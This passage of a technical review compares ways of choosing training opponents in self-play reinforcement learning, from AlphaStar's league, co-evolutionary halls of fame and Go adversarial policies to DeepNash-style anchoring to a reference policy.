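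StarCraft therefore has plenty of cycles, and the main agents mostly avoided them. The archive's contribution to this is harder to determine, because there was no full-size league without an archive for comparison, and the same run also used the anchor and the exploiters. The equilibrium also covers only players in the league, so it leaves out any strategy that no league agent found. The main agents could train against nearly all of these players.

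The validation agents were a partial check on this, since the league never trained against them. The main agents beat a growing share of these agents over the 44 days. The main exploiters also became less successful, which Vinyals and colleagues took as another sign that the main agents were getting more robust.

### Why the human matches did not test repeated exploitation

The final agents played 30 games per race on Battle.net, StarCraft's online matchmaking service. They reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Agents trained only with supervised learning had ranked above 84%.

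AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents did not know they were facing it. A human who suspected a weakness could not request a rematch, study earlier games and try the same attack again. When players identified an earlier version after 50 games, Vinyals and colleagues stopped that test, and they spread the final games over several accounts to avoid recognition. They acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

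AlphaStar's published games contain signs of exploitable weaknesses. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, point out that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds defensive cannons beside the opponent's base early in the game. The validation agents' strategies included a cannon rush, so a rising score against those agents did not guarantee that AlphaStar could withstand one from a human. Han and colleagues describe another game, in which AlphaStar ignored an enemy worker that had slipped out of sight near its base, then lost to an attack that began with that worker.

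### Later StarCraft leagues

Han and colleagues tried to reproduce the league with far less computation. Their system learned only the Zerg race on one map, and it processed training data at about a fiftieth of AlphaStar's rate. They found that PFSP was enough for the agent to keep surpassing its past versions, but not enough for it to discover robust or novel strategies.

Copying AlphaStar's exploiters did not solve the problem. The main agent never reset and kept improving, while each exploiter had to start again from the supervised agent and had too little time to catch up. Within five days, almost the whole league was building the same five kinds of unit. An earlier 20-day attempt had a similar result.

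Their solution was to take starting points as well as opponents from the archive. One new kind of exploiter starts from the predecessor with the best win rate against the main agent. Another starts from a predecessor that wins between 20% and 50% of the time, or from the supervised agent if there is none. A third starts from one of six supervised agents that specialise in different human strategies. The main agent's games were 25% self-play, 60% PFSP and 15% against forgotten opponents, close to AlphaStar's proportions.

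After 33 days, this league had 117 players with a much wider range of units, and the main agent beat almost all of them more than half the time. It also won four of five games against a human in the Master league, two tiers above the middle of the ladder. The new exploiters were not the only change, so the results don't show how much each change helped.

Filling the archive with strong exploiters also caused problems. At one stage, the main agent began to build anti-aircraft defences whenever its opponent walled off its base, before seeing any aircraft. A strong exploiter in the league was using that opening at the time. Han and colleagues also found that saving exploiters too often could add several strong players with similar strategies at once, which disrupted the main agent's training. PFSP makes this more likely because each near-copy of a difficult opponent gets its own high weight.

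Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, built a league called ROA-Star for Protoss players on one map. Over 50 days it produced 768 players, including 221 copies of the main agent. For comparison, they rebuilt AlphaStar's league and trained it for 10 days with the same resources. Its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent, as the exploiters in the original league had.

In ROA-Star, most exploiters follow a particular build order instead of searching freely. At each reset, half of all exploiters get a strategy that the main agent has trouble carrying out, and they start from the supervised agent. Another 30% get one of the main agent's most successful strategies and start from its current weights to refine it. The remaining 20% work as in AlphaStar. ROA-Star's agents also learn to predict what the opponent is building out of sight, and they earn a reward for scouting that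 improves the prediction.

After 10 days, each league's main agent played every player from both leagues:

| | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest win rate against any player | 1% | 44% |
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

The rebuilt AlphaStar agent won 70% of its games on average but almost never beat one of its opponents. Both leagues saved past players and used PFSP, so the difference came from which players the archive contained and how the agents responded to what they saw. Exploiters in the rebuilt league became less successful even though the main agent still had at least one glaring weakness, which casts doubt on the idea that failing exploiters are a sign of a robust main agent. But the original league trained for much longer with more computation, and may not have had the same flaw.

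The ability to predict the opponent improved win rates by itself. In a separate test after five days of training, an agent with this ability won 52% of games against one specialised strategy, compared with 22% for an agent without it. Against three other strategies, the improvement was between 6 and 10 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues also let professional players adapt to ROA-Star over repeated games, which AlphaStar's anonymous matches had prevented. Three professionals each played it 20 times, in two sessions a week apart. They could watch replays between games and try anything they liked, and two of them chose to be paid more for each win. ROA-Star won 12–8 against one and drew 10–10 with the other two. It was ahead of all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. None found a strategy that reliably beat it within 20 games, but given the downward trend,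 they might have found one in a longer series.

### Recent leagues in other games

Several systems from 2026 combine an agent's own snapshots with opponents from outside its training run. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws 75% of opponents from about 55 snapshots of the learner and the rest from 20 fixed policies, some of which race for lap time and ignore other vehicles. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses PFSP to choose among snapshots saved every 200 updates and adds games against scripted bots.

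*Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) tested how much such outsiders matter in the two-player card game Exploding Kittens. The league saved a snapshot of the learner every 10,000 games and never removed any, so the 30 fixed opponents made up a shrinking share of the league. Two versions of the training differed only in whether they reserved at least 40% of opponent choices for the fixed opponents. Two language models won 7.3% of their games against the agents trained with this minimum, compared with 14.8% against those trained without it. The agents trained with the minimum also did better against a random player and a rule-based bot.

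The same setting seemed to hurt performance against other trained agents. In a tournament of the 20 strongest agents from all versions, those trained with the minimum finished 17.7th on average, and those trained without it finished 14th. The comparison rests on only three agents with the minimum and five without, and each version had a single random seed.

The experiment also exposed a practical limit of PFSP, which can only choose from existing opponents. Most draws used f_var, which should lead to even matches, yet learners were still winning between 66% and 82% of their games near the end of training. This was partly because the learner always moved first, which is an advantage in this game, but the learners had also become stronger than most of the available opponents.

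*AgilePE* repeated AlphaStar's comparison of methods for choosing training opponents, this time in a drone simulation where a pursuer tries to keep an evader in view. With equal training data for each role, latest-copy self-play produced the best average results for both pursuers and evaders against opponents from all three methods. PFSP pursuers did better than FSP pursuers against every group of evaders.

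Pursuers trained by latest-copy self-play again got worse against an older opponent. Against a fixed evader from a third of the way through training, one pursuer kept its target in view 73% of the time at that stage but only 54% at the end. In a second run, the figure fell from 71% to 43%. Evaders trained on past opponents were also better at staying out of a simple scripted pursuer's view. It saw them 5% to 6% of the time, compared with 12% for evaders trained by latest-copy self-play. The exact rankings are uncertain because each method had only two runs, but the trade-off resembles the one in StarCraft. Agents learned faster against the latest copy, while training against past copies helped them keep what they had learned.

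## Does beating every ancestor make an agent better against strangers?

An agent that beats all its ancestors has probably not been cycling or forgetting, but it may still lose to opponents from outside its own training run. Researchers in competitive co-evolution found this problem in the 1990s. In one of their experiments, robots evolved against their rivals' entire history improved more steadily than robots evolved against recent rivals, but tended to lose when the two groups competed. In Go, a program that had learned to beat nine adversaries in turn lost 81% of its games to a new one that took less than a twentieth as much computation to train.

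### Three kinds of progress

Suppose evolving predators catch 30% of their prey in generation 50 and 60% in generation 100. The predators may have become better hunters, the prey may have become worse at escaping, or the predators may have found a counter to the prey's current behaviour. A flat score is just as hard to interpret, because both sides may be improving at the same rate. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless", since each generation faces different opponents.

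Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, argues that much of the confusion comes from treating three kinds of progress as one:

- Local progress is improvement against current opponents.
- Historical progress is improvement against opponents from earlier generations.
- Global progress is improvement against all possible opponents.

The rock-paper-scissors agent that trains against its latest copy makes local progress forever but never makes historical or global progress. Training against an archive rewards historical progress directly. Designers usually want global progress, which they can only estimate because no agent can be tested against every possible opponent. The best available test uses opponents from independent training runs, or opponents built for the purpose, such as AlphaStar's validation agents. Opponents from later in the same run are a weaker substitute because,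 although an early agent has never played them, they descend from opponents it has played.

### How to read a tournament between generations

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced a plot of "current individual against ancestral opponents", or CIAO. After a run, researchers play the best individual of each generation against the best opponent from that generation and from every earlier one. Each result becomes a shaded cell in a grid. Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, used a fuller version called a master tournament, which also includes opponents from later generations. With two populations, the master tournament is a square made of two CIAO plots, one for each side, joined along the diagonal.

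The two invented tables below show master tournaments for a single line of six versions. Each cell gives the result for the version on the left, as a win (W), draw (D) or loss (L). The first line improves steadily:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | D | L | L | L | L | L |
| v2 | W | D | L | L | L | L |
| v3 | W | W | D | L | L | L |
| v4 | W | W | W | D | L | L |
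| v5 | W | W | W | W | D | L |
| v6 | W | W | W | W | W | D |

The second line cycles through rock, paper and scissors:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | D | L | W | D | L | W |
| v2 | W | D | L | W | D | L |
| v3 | L | W | D | L | W | D |
| v4 | D | L | W | D | L | W |
| v5 | W | D | L | W | D | L |
| v6 | L | W | D | L | W | D |

The cells just below the diagonal are the same in both tables, because every version beats the one before it. But in the first table every other cell below the diagonal is also a win, while in the second, wins, losses and draws form diagonal stripes.

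Reading down a column shows how successive versions do against the same opponent. Against version 4, the first line's results go from losses to a draw to wins, while the second line's results cycle. If a win has a loss below it in the same column, the line has lost the ability to beat that opponent. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, look for this pattern in tournaments between simulated creatures that compete for a cube. They sampled about every tenth generation of a 500-generation run, which cut the number of matches by a factor of 100 and made long-term trends easier to see.

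Real plots are rarely this clear. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 in the literature, of which eight showed progress, four showed little change and ten had an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. None had regular diagonal stripes. Some researchers had taken tartan plots as evidence of cycling. To test this, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations.

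When each player was a set of three probabilities, the populations cycled regularly and the plot had stripes. The cycles became irregular and the plot showed a tartan pattern when each player was instead a small machine that chose its next move according to the opponent's last one. Cartlidge and Bullock then gave every player an equal chance of reproducing, whatever its score. The populations now drifted at random, but the plot was still tartan, so they had to look at the strategies themselves to tell cycling from drift. With selection, whenever one population turned to rock, the other turned to paper, but no sequence repeated once selection was removed.

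Even a table in which every version beats all its ancestors is no evidence of how they would do against strangers, because the table would look the same if a stranger could beat all six versions. Miconi and Channon therefore also played creatures from different runs against each other.

### The hall of fame

Evolutionary computing had a version of training against past selves two decades before AlphaStar. Evolutionary algorithms often copied their best individuals unchanged into the next generation to preserve good genes. In 1997, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed also saving individuals to test later ones. Their "hall of fame" permanently keeps the best individual of every generation, and each new individual plays against a random sample of them. The saved individuals serve only as opponents, and all offspring come from the current population.

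Rosin and Belew's test games included three-dimensional tic-tac-toe and Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps. Nim has a known perfect strategy, so researchers can judge a player without relying on its results against other players. According to Nolfi and Floreano, the hall of fame sometimes did better than the usual practice of testing individuals only against the current or previous generation.

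Drawing evenly from a hall of fame is close to what fictitious self-play later did with neural networks. Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack's "Nash memory" of 2003 is closer to PSRO. It stores a set of strategies and the equilibrium mixture over them, and adds a new strategy only if it beats that mixture on average. It then recomputes the mixture and moves any strategies that drop out of it to a reserve of limited size. A hall of fame is meant to produce a single individual that beats many opponents, whereas the Nash memory produces a mixture that is hard to exploit.

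### The experiment behind the main objection

Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, object that a hall of fame causes "ossification". Because the archive keeps growing and is sampled evenly, current opponents make up a shrinking share of the test. Selection then favours individuals that suit the history of one run, which may not help them elsewhere. As evidence, they cite Nolfi and Floreano's finding that individuals evolved with a hall of fame could lose to those evolved without one.

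Nolfi and Floreano evolved controllers for small wheeled robots, a predator and its prey, in simulation. The predator had a camera, and the prey could move twice as fast but had only short-range sensors with a blind spot at the back. Each population had 100 individuals and evolved for 100 generations. Each individual played ten contests, which the predator won if it touched the prey within the 50-second limit. The best 20 individuals in each population produced the next generation. Nolfi and Floreano repeated each experiment ten times.

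In "standard" co-evolution, the ten opponents were the best individuals of the ten preceding generations. With the hall of fame, they were drawn at random from all previous generations, so by generation 100, on average only about one of the ten would come from the last ten generations.

Standard co-evolution led predators and prey to cycle through the same strategies. When predators chased their prey, the prey did best by moving fast. The predators then did better by waiting for the prey to come close. This made it safer for the prey to stay still, which made chasing effective again. In the best run, the prey discovered fast movement in generation 21, abandoned it 15 generations later and rediscovered it in generations 58 and 98.

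With the hall of fame, both sides improved fairly steadily. Nolfi and Floreano then took the best individuals from each run and played the two groups against each other. They repeated the whole comparison after giving the prey a camera with a wide field of view:

| Prey's sensors | Master tournament, standard | Master tournament, hall of fame | Matches between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range only | No lasting improvement | Steady improvement | Hall of fame tended to do better |
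| Short-range and camera | Improvement | Greater improvement | Standard tended to do better |

The objection is based on the second row. The hall of fame produced more historical progress, but its robots tended to do worse against strangers. Nolfi and Floreano's explanation is that prey with a camera could respond to a better predator by refining their strategy instead of switching to a different one. Both sides then kept improving without help, and the contests spent on old opponents could have been better used on current ones.

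This evidence is weaker than later summaries suggest. Nolfi and Floreano report large differences between repetitions, and one of the four comparisons in the camera experiment went the other way: hall-of-fame predators caught standard prey more often than hall-of-fame prey. The standard robots also had a short archive, because they faced champions from ten previous generations. The experiment therefore shows that a long archive can be worse than a short one, but not whether agents can do without one. Miconi and Channon nevertheless call the standard method "naked" co-evolution, and their paper on 3D creatures describes it as testing against the previous generation's champion.

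The first row also supports part of the objection. The hall of fame looked far better in the master tournament, but its advantage in direct matches was smaller than Nolfi and Floreano expected from the tournament results.

They also tested how general their best robots were by freezing a champion and evolving a new population from scratch against it. For champions from the experiments described so far, evolution always found specialists that beat them nearly every time, even when the champion came from a run with clear historical progress. It failed only in a harder setting, with 13 obstacles and light sensors in place of cameras. There, eight of ten attempts to evolve predators produced ones that caught the champion prey less than 15% of the time. The first random predators almost never caught anything, so there were no differences for selection to act on. Evolving prey that could escape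 the champion predators was still easy.

Nolfi and Floreano conclude that some tasks may have no completely general strategy, because every individual has a simple counter. Cycling would then be a reasonable response, since the best a population can do is adapt to its current opponents. A mixture of past players might still do well, as in rock-paper-scissors, but a tournament between individual champions cannot show this.

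Miconi and Channon's own algorithm has no separate archive. It plays random members of the population against each other and removes an individual after N defeats. Strong individuals can survive for a long time, so the population acts as its own archive. Individuals that no longer pose a challenge eventually disappear.

### Three archives against a method without one

Nolfi returned to the question 27 years later with much more computing power. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared three archive methods with one that keeps no archive. Simulated predator and prey robots moved in a 3-by-3-metre arena, and the prey were about 18% faster. A predator scored between 0 and 1, with higher scores for earlier catches, and the prey scored 1 minus that number. Each robot had a recurrent neural network as its controller, which gave it some memory of what it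 had just sensed.

In all four methods, a parent network produced 40 slightly altered copies of itself in each generation. Each copy played ten opponents, and the parent's weights then moved in the direction that the results favoured. The methods differed in the number of parents and the source of opponents:

| Method | Parents on each side | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 1 | Drawn evenly from the best individuals of all past generations, as in a hall of fame |
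| Maxsolve* | 1 | Drawn from an archive of at most 25,000, which drops individuals that another member consistently equals or beats |
| Archive* | 10 | Drawn from one archive that ten separate populations fill together |
| Generalist | 80 | Chosen from the 80 current parents on the other side |

The Generalist method, which Simione and Nolfi introduced in 2021, works in rounds of 20 generations:

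1. It plays all 80 parents on each side against one another.
2. It copies ten parents at random and picks the ten opponents that do best against them.
3. It trains the copies against those ten opponents for 20 generations.
4. It tests the trained copies against all 80 opponents and uses the best copies to replace the worst parents, provided that the copies score higher.

Each copy trains against ten agents but is tested against all 80, so a copy that improves against its ten training opponents but gets worse against the others is unlikely to survive. The Archive and Archive* methods have no such check. They use the sampled opponents to determine how a parent should change, then keep the result without testing it against any others.

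Every run lasted 75 billion simulation steps, including those Generalist spent on testing. Nolfi and Pagliuca ran each method ten times and measured progress in two ways. First, they divided each run into ten phases and held a master tournament between them. A line that had improved throughout would do better the further back its opponents came from. Second, they took the best predator and the best prey from each of the 40 runs and played every predator against every prey. Only one of each champion's 40 opponents came from its own run.

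| Method | Phases back over which the final robots did steadily better | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 4 | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 4 | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 3 for predators, 5 for prey | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | All 10 | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Generalist did significantly better than all the other methods, for both predators and prey. Archive* did significantly better than Archive, which suggests that opponents from several separate populations are more useful than those from a single line's history. Maxsolve* and Archive did not differ significantly. Nolfi and Pagliuca also rank Archive* above Maxsolve* in their conclusion, but when the two were compared directly, neither the predators' advantage nor the prey's was statistically significant.

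Under all four methods, later robots usually did better than earlier ones, even against opponents from future generations. Only Generalist improved in every phase. The three archive methods had setbacks in some phases, but improved in more. Two statements in the abstract therefore seem to conflict, because one is that all four methods "lead to global progress in the long term" and the other is that only Generalist can produce global progress during evolution. The second should read "continuous global progress".

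The evidence for global progress over time is also indirect, because it comes from matches against future opponents in the same run. Nolfi and Pagliuca played robots from different runs against each other only at the end. Those matches show which method produced the best final robots, but not whether each method's robots had steadily improved against strangers.

The setbacks under the Archive method are surprising, since its robots trained against opponents drawn from their rivals' whole history. Sampling may be part of the reason. Once an archive holds 25,000 individuals, drawing ten per generation selects each one only once every 2,500 generations on average. A robot could lose the ability to beat an old opponent long before meeting it again.

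Generalist's success doesn't show that memory is unnecessary. The method replaces only parents that do badly, so a strong one may stay unchanged for many rounds, much as in Miconi and Channon's algorithm. Generalist also had 80 parents on each side, while the other methods had one or ten, and the experiment did not separate the effect of this variety from the effect of testing against extra opponents. None of the four methods trained robots only against the latest opponents, so the results cannot show how much the archives helped.

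Even Generalist, the best method, produced predators with weaknesses. Two of its predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey champions from the other methods. Another was good against most opponents but spun harmlessly on the spot when one prey moved back and forth in front of it.

### Superhuman Go programs and weak adversaries

Go programs have a much more serious weakness of this kind. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, a leading open-source program that learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. The adversary learned only from its own moves, but while planning ahead it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

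The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges. In these positions, KataGo fails to detect that a large ring of its own stones is about to be captured. The adversary also won some games against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use the method without a computer's help.

KataGo's rating against other strong programs and players did not reveal this flaw. A stronger version of KataGo would beat all the earlier versions, so a master tournament between them would probably show the same steady progress as the table above. None of those versions would have set up the positions that exposed the flaw.

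An obvious remedy is to train the program against the adversaries. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), two of which used past attacks. In the first, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of self-play games from positions typical of the attack, beginning in December 2022. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions.

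The second defence was closer to an archive, though one of past games rather than past opponents. Tseng and colleagues trained a defender and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It met only one adversary at a time, but its training data included games from all the earlier rounds.

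The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each defender. KataGo's strength depends partly on how far it searches before each move, which they count in "visits". They estimate that it is superhuman at 64 visits or more.

| Defender | Adversary | Defender's visits | Adversary's wins |
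|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | New, using a different weakness | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | Retrained, same weakness | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | Retrained, same weakness | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Next adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | New, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
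| Defender after nine rounds | The same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained, same weakness | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defender made historical progress without matching global progress. With enough search, it beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, losing only a low single-digit percentage of games. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the old games in its training data. Yet the next adversary in the series won 42% of the time, even when the defender searched very deeply. The separate adversary had never met any of the earlier defenders, and training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender.

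All these adversaries exploited the same weakness. They varied the size and position of the ring and of the stones inside it, but a human who understood the danger could handle each variant about equally easily. The defender learned to handle the variants it had seen but did not learn the general rule. Its archive was also narrow, since each adversary was a retrained version of the one before. For the robots, an archive filled by ten separate populations worked better than one filled by a single lineage, and the same might be true here.

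Training against past attacks made new attacks harder, but not impossible. The separate adversary won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits, and more training did not help it. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at that setting.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap, since defending against any fixed attack took little computation. But over the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. A larger archive would need a way to produce opponents that differ from one another using less computation.

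The transformer's losses show that the original network design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play itself. A program that plays only against an equally strong opponent that evaluates positions the same way has little incentive to explore positions that both misjudge. They propose PSRO and other methods that train a population of strategies as possible remedies, but did not test them.

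In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 after losing the first game, as the Korean journalist 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin won the second game by simplifying the opening and protecting that lead. This was ordinary good play, so it is not evidence about the weakness that the adversaries exploited, and the question remains open.

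A month later, Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to be bad at the game. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Ke said that researchers first used very weak programs to beat strong ones, and that humans then copied the method and won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. The method closely resembles the attack that Wang and colleagues published. However, Ke's remark is not a test result, and he did not say which versions of the programs still lose this way.

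## When does self-play stay stable without an archive?

Training against only the latest copy works when general skill decides most games, as in chess and Go. It can also work in games with many counter-strategies, such as Stratego, if training penalises the learner for moving away from a reference policy. In a 2025 comparison covering 7,000 training runs, simple learners with such a penalty were usually harder to exploit than the original versions of neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) and PSRO, the only versions of those methods tested.

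### General skill and counter-strategies

Most games have both a transitive part, where the more skilled player wins, and a cyclic part, where strategies counter one another. Self-play against only the latest copy tends to stay stable when the learner can beat that copy more easily by improving its overall skill than by countering the copy's particular strategy.

Suppose a player's results depend on a skill rating and on a choice among three openings that counter one another like rock, paper and scissors. Countering the opponent's opening is worth 50 rating points. If each new version gains 100 points of skill, it beats every earlier version, whatever openings they use. If each gains only 10 points and also switches to the opening that counters its predecessor's, the newest version loses to the version two back, which is only 20 points weaker and has the better opening. It draws with the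 version five back, because its 50-point skill lead cancels the worse opening, and it beats every version older than that. The agent cycles only among recent versions and still improves.

If the agents did not gain skill, the cycle would never end. Balduzzi and colleagues found that PSRO greatly outperformed latest-copy self-play in Blotto, a game with a large cyclic component in which players divide troops among battlefields.

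### Spinning tops

The balance between the two parts may change as players improve. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents general skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that counter one another. The shape is widest in the middle because there are many ways to play moderately well but few ways to play very well or very badly.

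Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be enormous. In their construction, each strategy identifies itself to the opponent through its first moves. Both players then steer the game to the result that a prearranged table assigns to that pairing. If each player can send n bits before a win or a loss becomes impossible, the game contains every possible pattern of results among 2ⁿ strategies, including one cycle that runs through all of them. Tic-tac-toe allows about 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Sensible people would not play these strategies, but Czarnecki and colleagues argue that such cycles may affect learning algorithms more than they affect people.

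One way to work out how many past opponents a learner needs is to use a simplified game made of layers. Every strategy beats everything in the layers below, and cycles occur only within a layer. The learner keeps a fixed number of past strategies, and each new strategy must beat them all. Suppose one layer consists of rock, paper and scissors. A learner that keeps only its latest strategy can cycle there forever. If it keeps both rock and paper, nothing in the layer beats both, so its next strategy must come from a higher layer.

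In general, the learner keeps improving if its archive is at least as large as the layer containing its strongest strategy. If the learner is still below the widest layer, the archive must be as large as that layer. The required archive is therefore largest until the learner reaches middling skill, then shrinks towards the top. Agents that plan ahead, or start by imitating people as AlphaStar did, begin at a higher skill level and may need fewer past opponents. Designers can't use this result to choose an archive size, because finding the widest layer would require searching the whole game.

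Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards, and on match results from the AlphaStar league. For each board game, they collected about 1,000 players by running search programs with different settings, some of which tried to lose. They sorted the players into groups by repeatedly setting aside those in the equilibrium, as *Simulation-Free PSRO* later did. The groups were largest at medium skill.

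They then simulated training with an archive that started with the weakest players. At each step, they replaced the oldest player in the archive with the weakest player that beat the archive on average. Training cycled when the archive was small, but above a critical size almost every simulation reached the best players. In the disc game, training cycled at every archive size, while in a game decided entirely by ratings, an archive of one player was enough to reach the best players.

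This evidence is weakest for the games where archives seem most useful. None of the eight board games has hidden information, and the simulated learner picked from a fixed list instead of training. StarCraft has hidden information, but AlphaStar's agents had trained to beat earlier ones. That training by itself makes the earliest agents look as if they were trying to lose, a problem Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge. Blotto did not have the predicted shape, because stronger play requires mixing more strategies, and Kuhn poker appeared to resemble Blotto.

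### Games where the latest copy was enough

AlphaZero trained against its latest network and dropped AlphaGo Zero's test of each new network against the best earlier one. Chess, shogi and Go suit this method because both players see the whole board and the best strategy never needs to randomise. However, stable training does not guarantee that a program is hard to exploit, as the adversaries that beat KataGo showed.

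Hidden information alone does not make an archive necessary. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, compared training opponents in a card game in which four players race to get rid of their cards. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games against three copies of each test opponent. "Random" chooses any legal play, "Greedy" plays its weakest legal combination, and "Smart" follows hand-written strategic rules. An agent as good as its opponents would win 25% of games. The table gives win rates for two learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and Monte Carlo Q, which estimates the value of each play from final scores:

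| Algorithm | Training opponents | Against Random | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Latest copy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO | Snapshots | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO | Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Latest copy | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Snapshots | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

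Training against the latest copy came first in all six comparisons, even against Smart, which the agents in the third and sixth rows had trained to beat. Patwa suggests that snapshots waste training time on mistakes the learner has already learned to punish, though they might help in longer runs. With 1,000 games per result, the gaps between latest-copy and snapshot training for PPO are small enough to be due to chance, and each agent comes from a single training run. The results therefore do not establish that snapshots did harm, though they give no sign that snapshots helped.

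*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a much stronger result in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players expand armies across a map they can only partly see. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, playing only against its current version. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it led the public rankings in all ten weeks of a two-month trial. An earlier agent had needed human games, extra rewards and a population of opponents to reach the top 25.

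Past versions of the learner still contributed to the network that Straka and colleagues deployed, which was a running average of the learner's weights over training. This average was consistently stronger than the latest version. They also used an entropy bonus, which rewards the learner for keeping its choices random and so discourages it from settling on a narrow strategy.

Self-play has also worked for simulated driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion km of driving without any human data. It averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation and set records on three benchmarks. According to *SHRED* (2026), a paper on simulated traffic, one shared policy controls the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and most of the variety comes from extra inputs that change how each one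 behaves. These inputs supply some of the variety that an archive would otherwise provide.

Driving also gives the learner little incentive to cycle because it is not zero-sum, and most road users can reach their destinations safely at the same time. The greater risk is that self-play produces conventions that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses this by rewarding driving agents for behaving like a model trained on human data. The original results may also be hard to match. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on the original approach with different software and several training changes, but the resulting policies did not perform as well.

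### Anchoring to a reference policy

The main alternative to an archive of opponents is an anchor, or reference policy. AlphaStar's anchor imitated human players, but later methods need no human data. DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learned from scratch to play Stratego at the level of human experts. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. DeepNash repeats three steps:

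1. Change the rewards so that each player pays a penalty for departing from the reference policy. One player's penalty counts as the other's gain, which keeps the game zero-sum.
2. Train by self-play on the changed game until the policy settles at its equilibrium.
3. Make that policy the new reference and return to step 1.

The learner always plays its latest copy. The method keeps one old policy at a time, and the learner never plays against it.

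The disc game shows why this works. Without a penalty, a learner that takes small steps against its latest copy circles the equilibrium at the centre forever. Now add a penalty of α/2 times the squared distance from a reference point r. (DeepNash measures the difference between policies in another way, but the effect is similar.) If z is the learner's position, written as a complex number, it moves according to

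dz/dt = −iz − α(z − r).

The first term carries the learner around the centre and the second pulls it towards the reference, so it spirals into the point αr/(α + i). That point's distance from the centre is α/√(1 + α²) times the reference's. With α = 0.5 and a reference at distance 1, the learner settles at a distance of 0.45. If each settling point becomes the next reference, the distance falls to 0.20, then 0.09, then 0.04. Each distance equals the exploitability of the learner's policy at that point, so the designer can deploy the latest policy without averaging.

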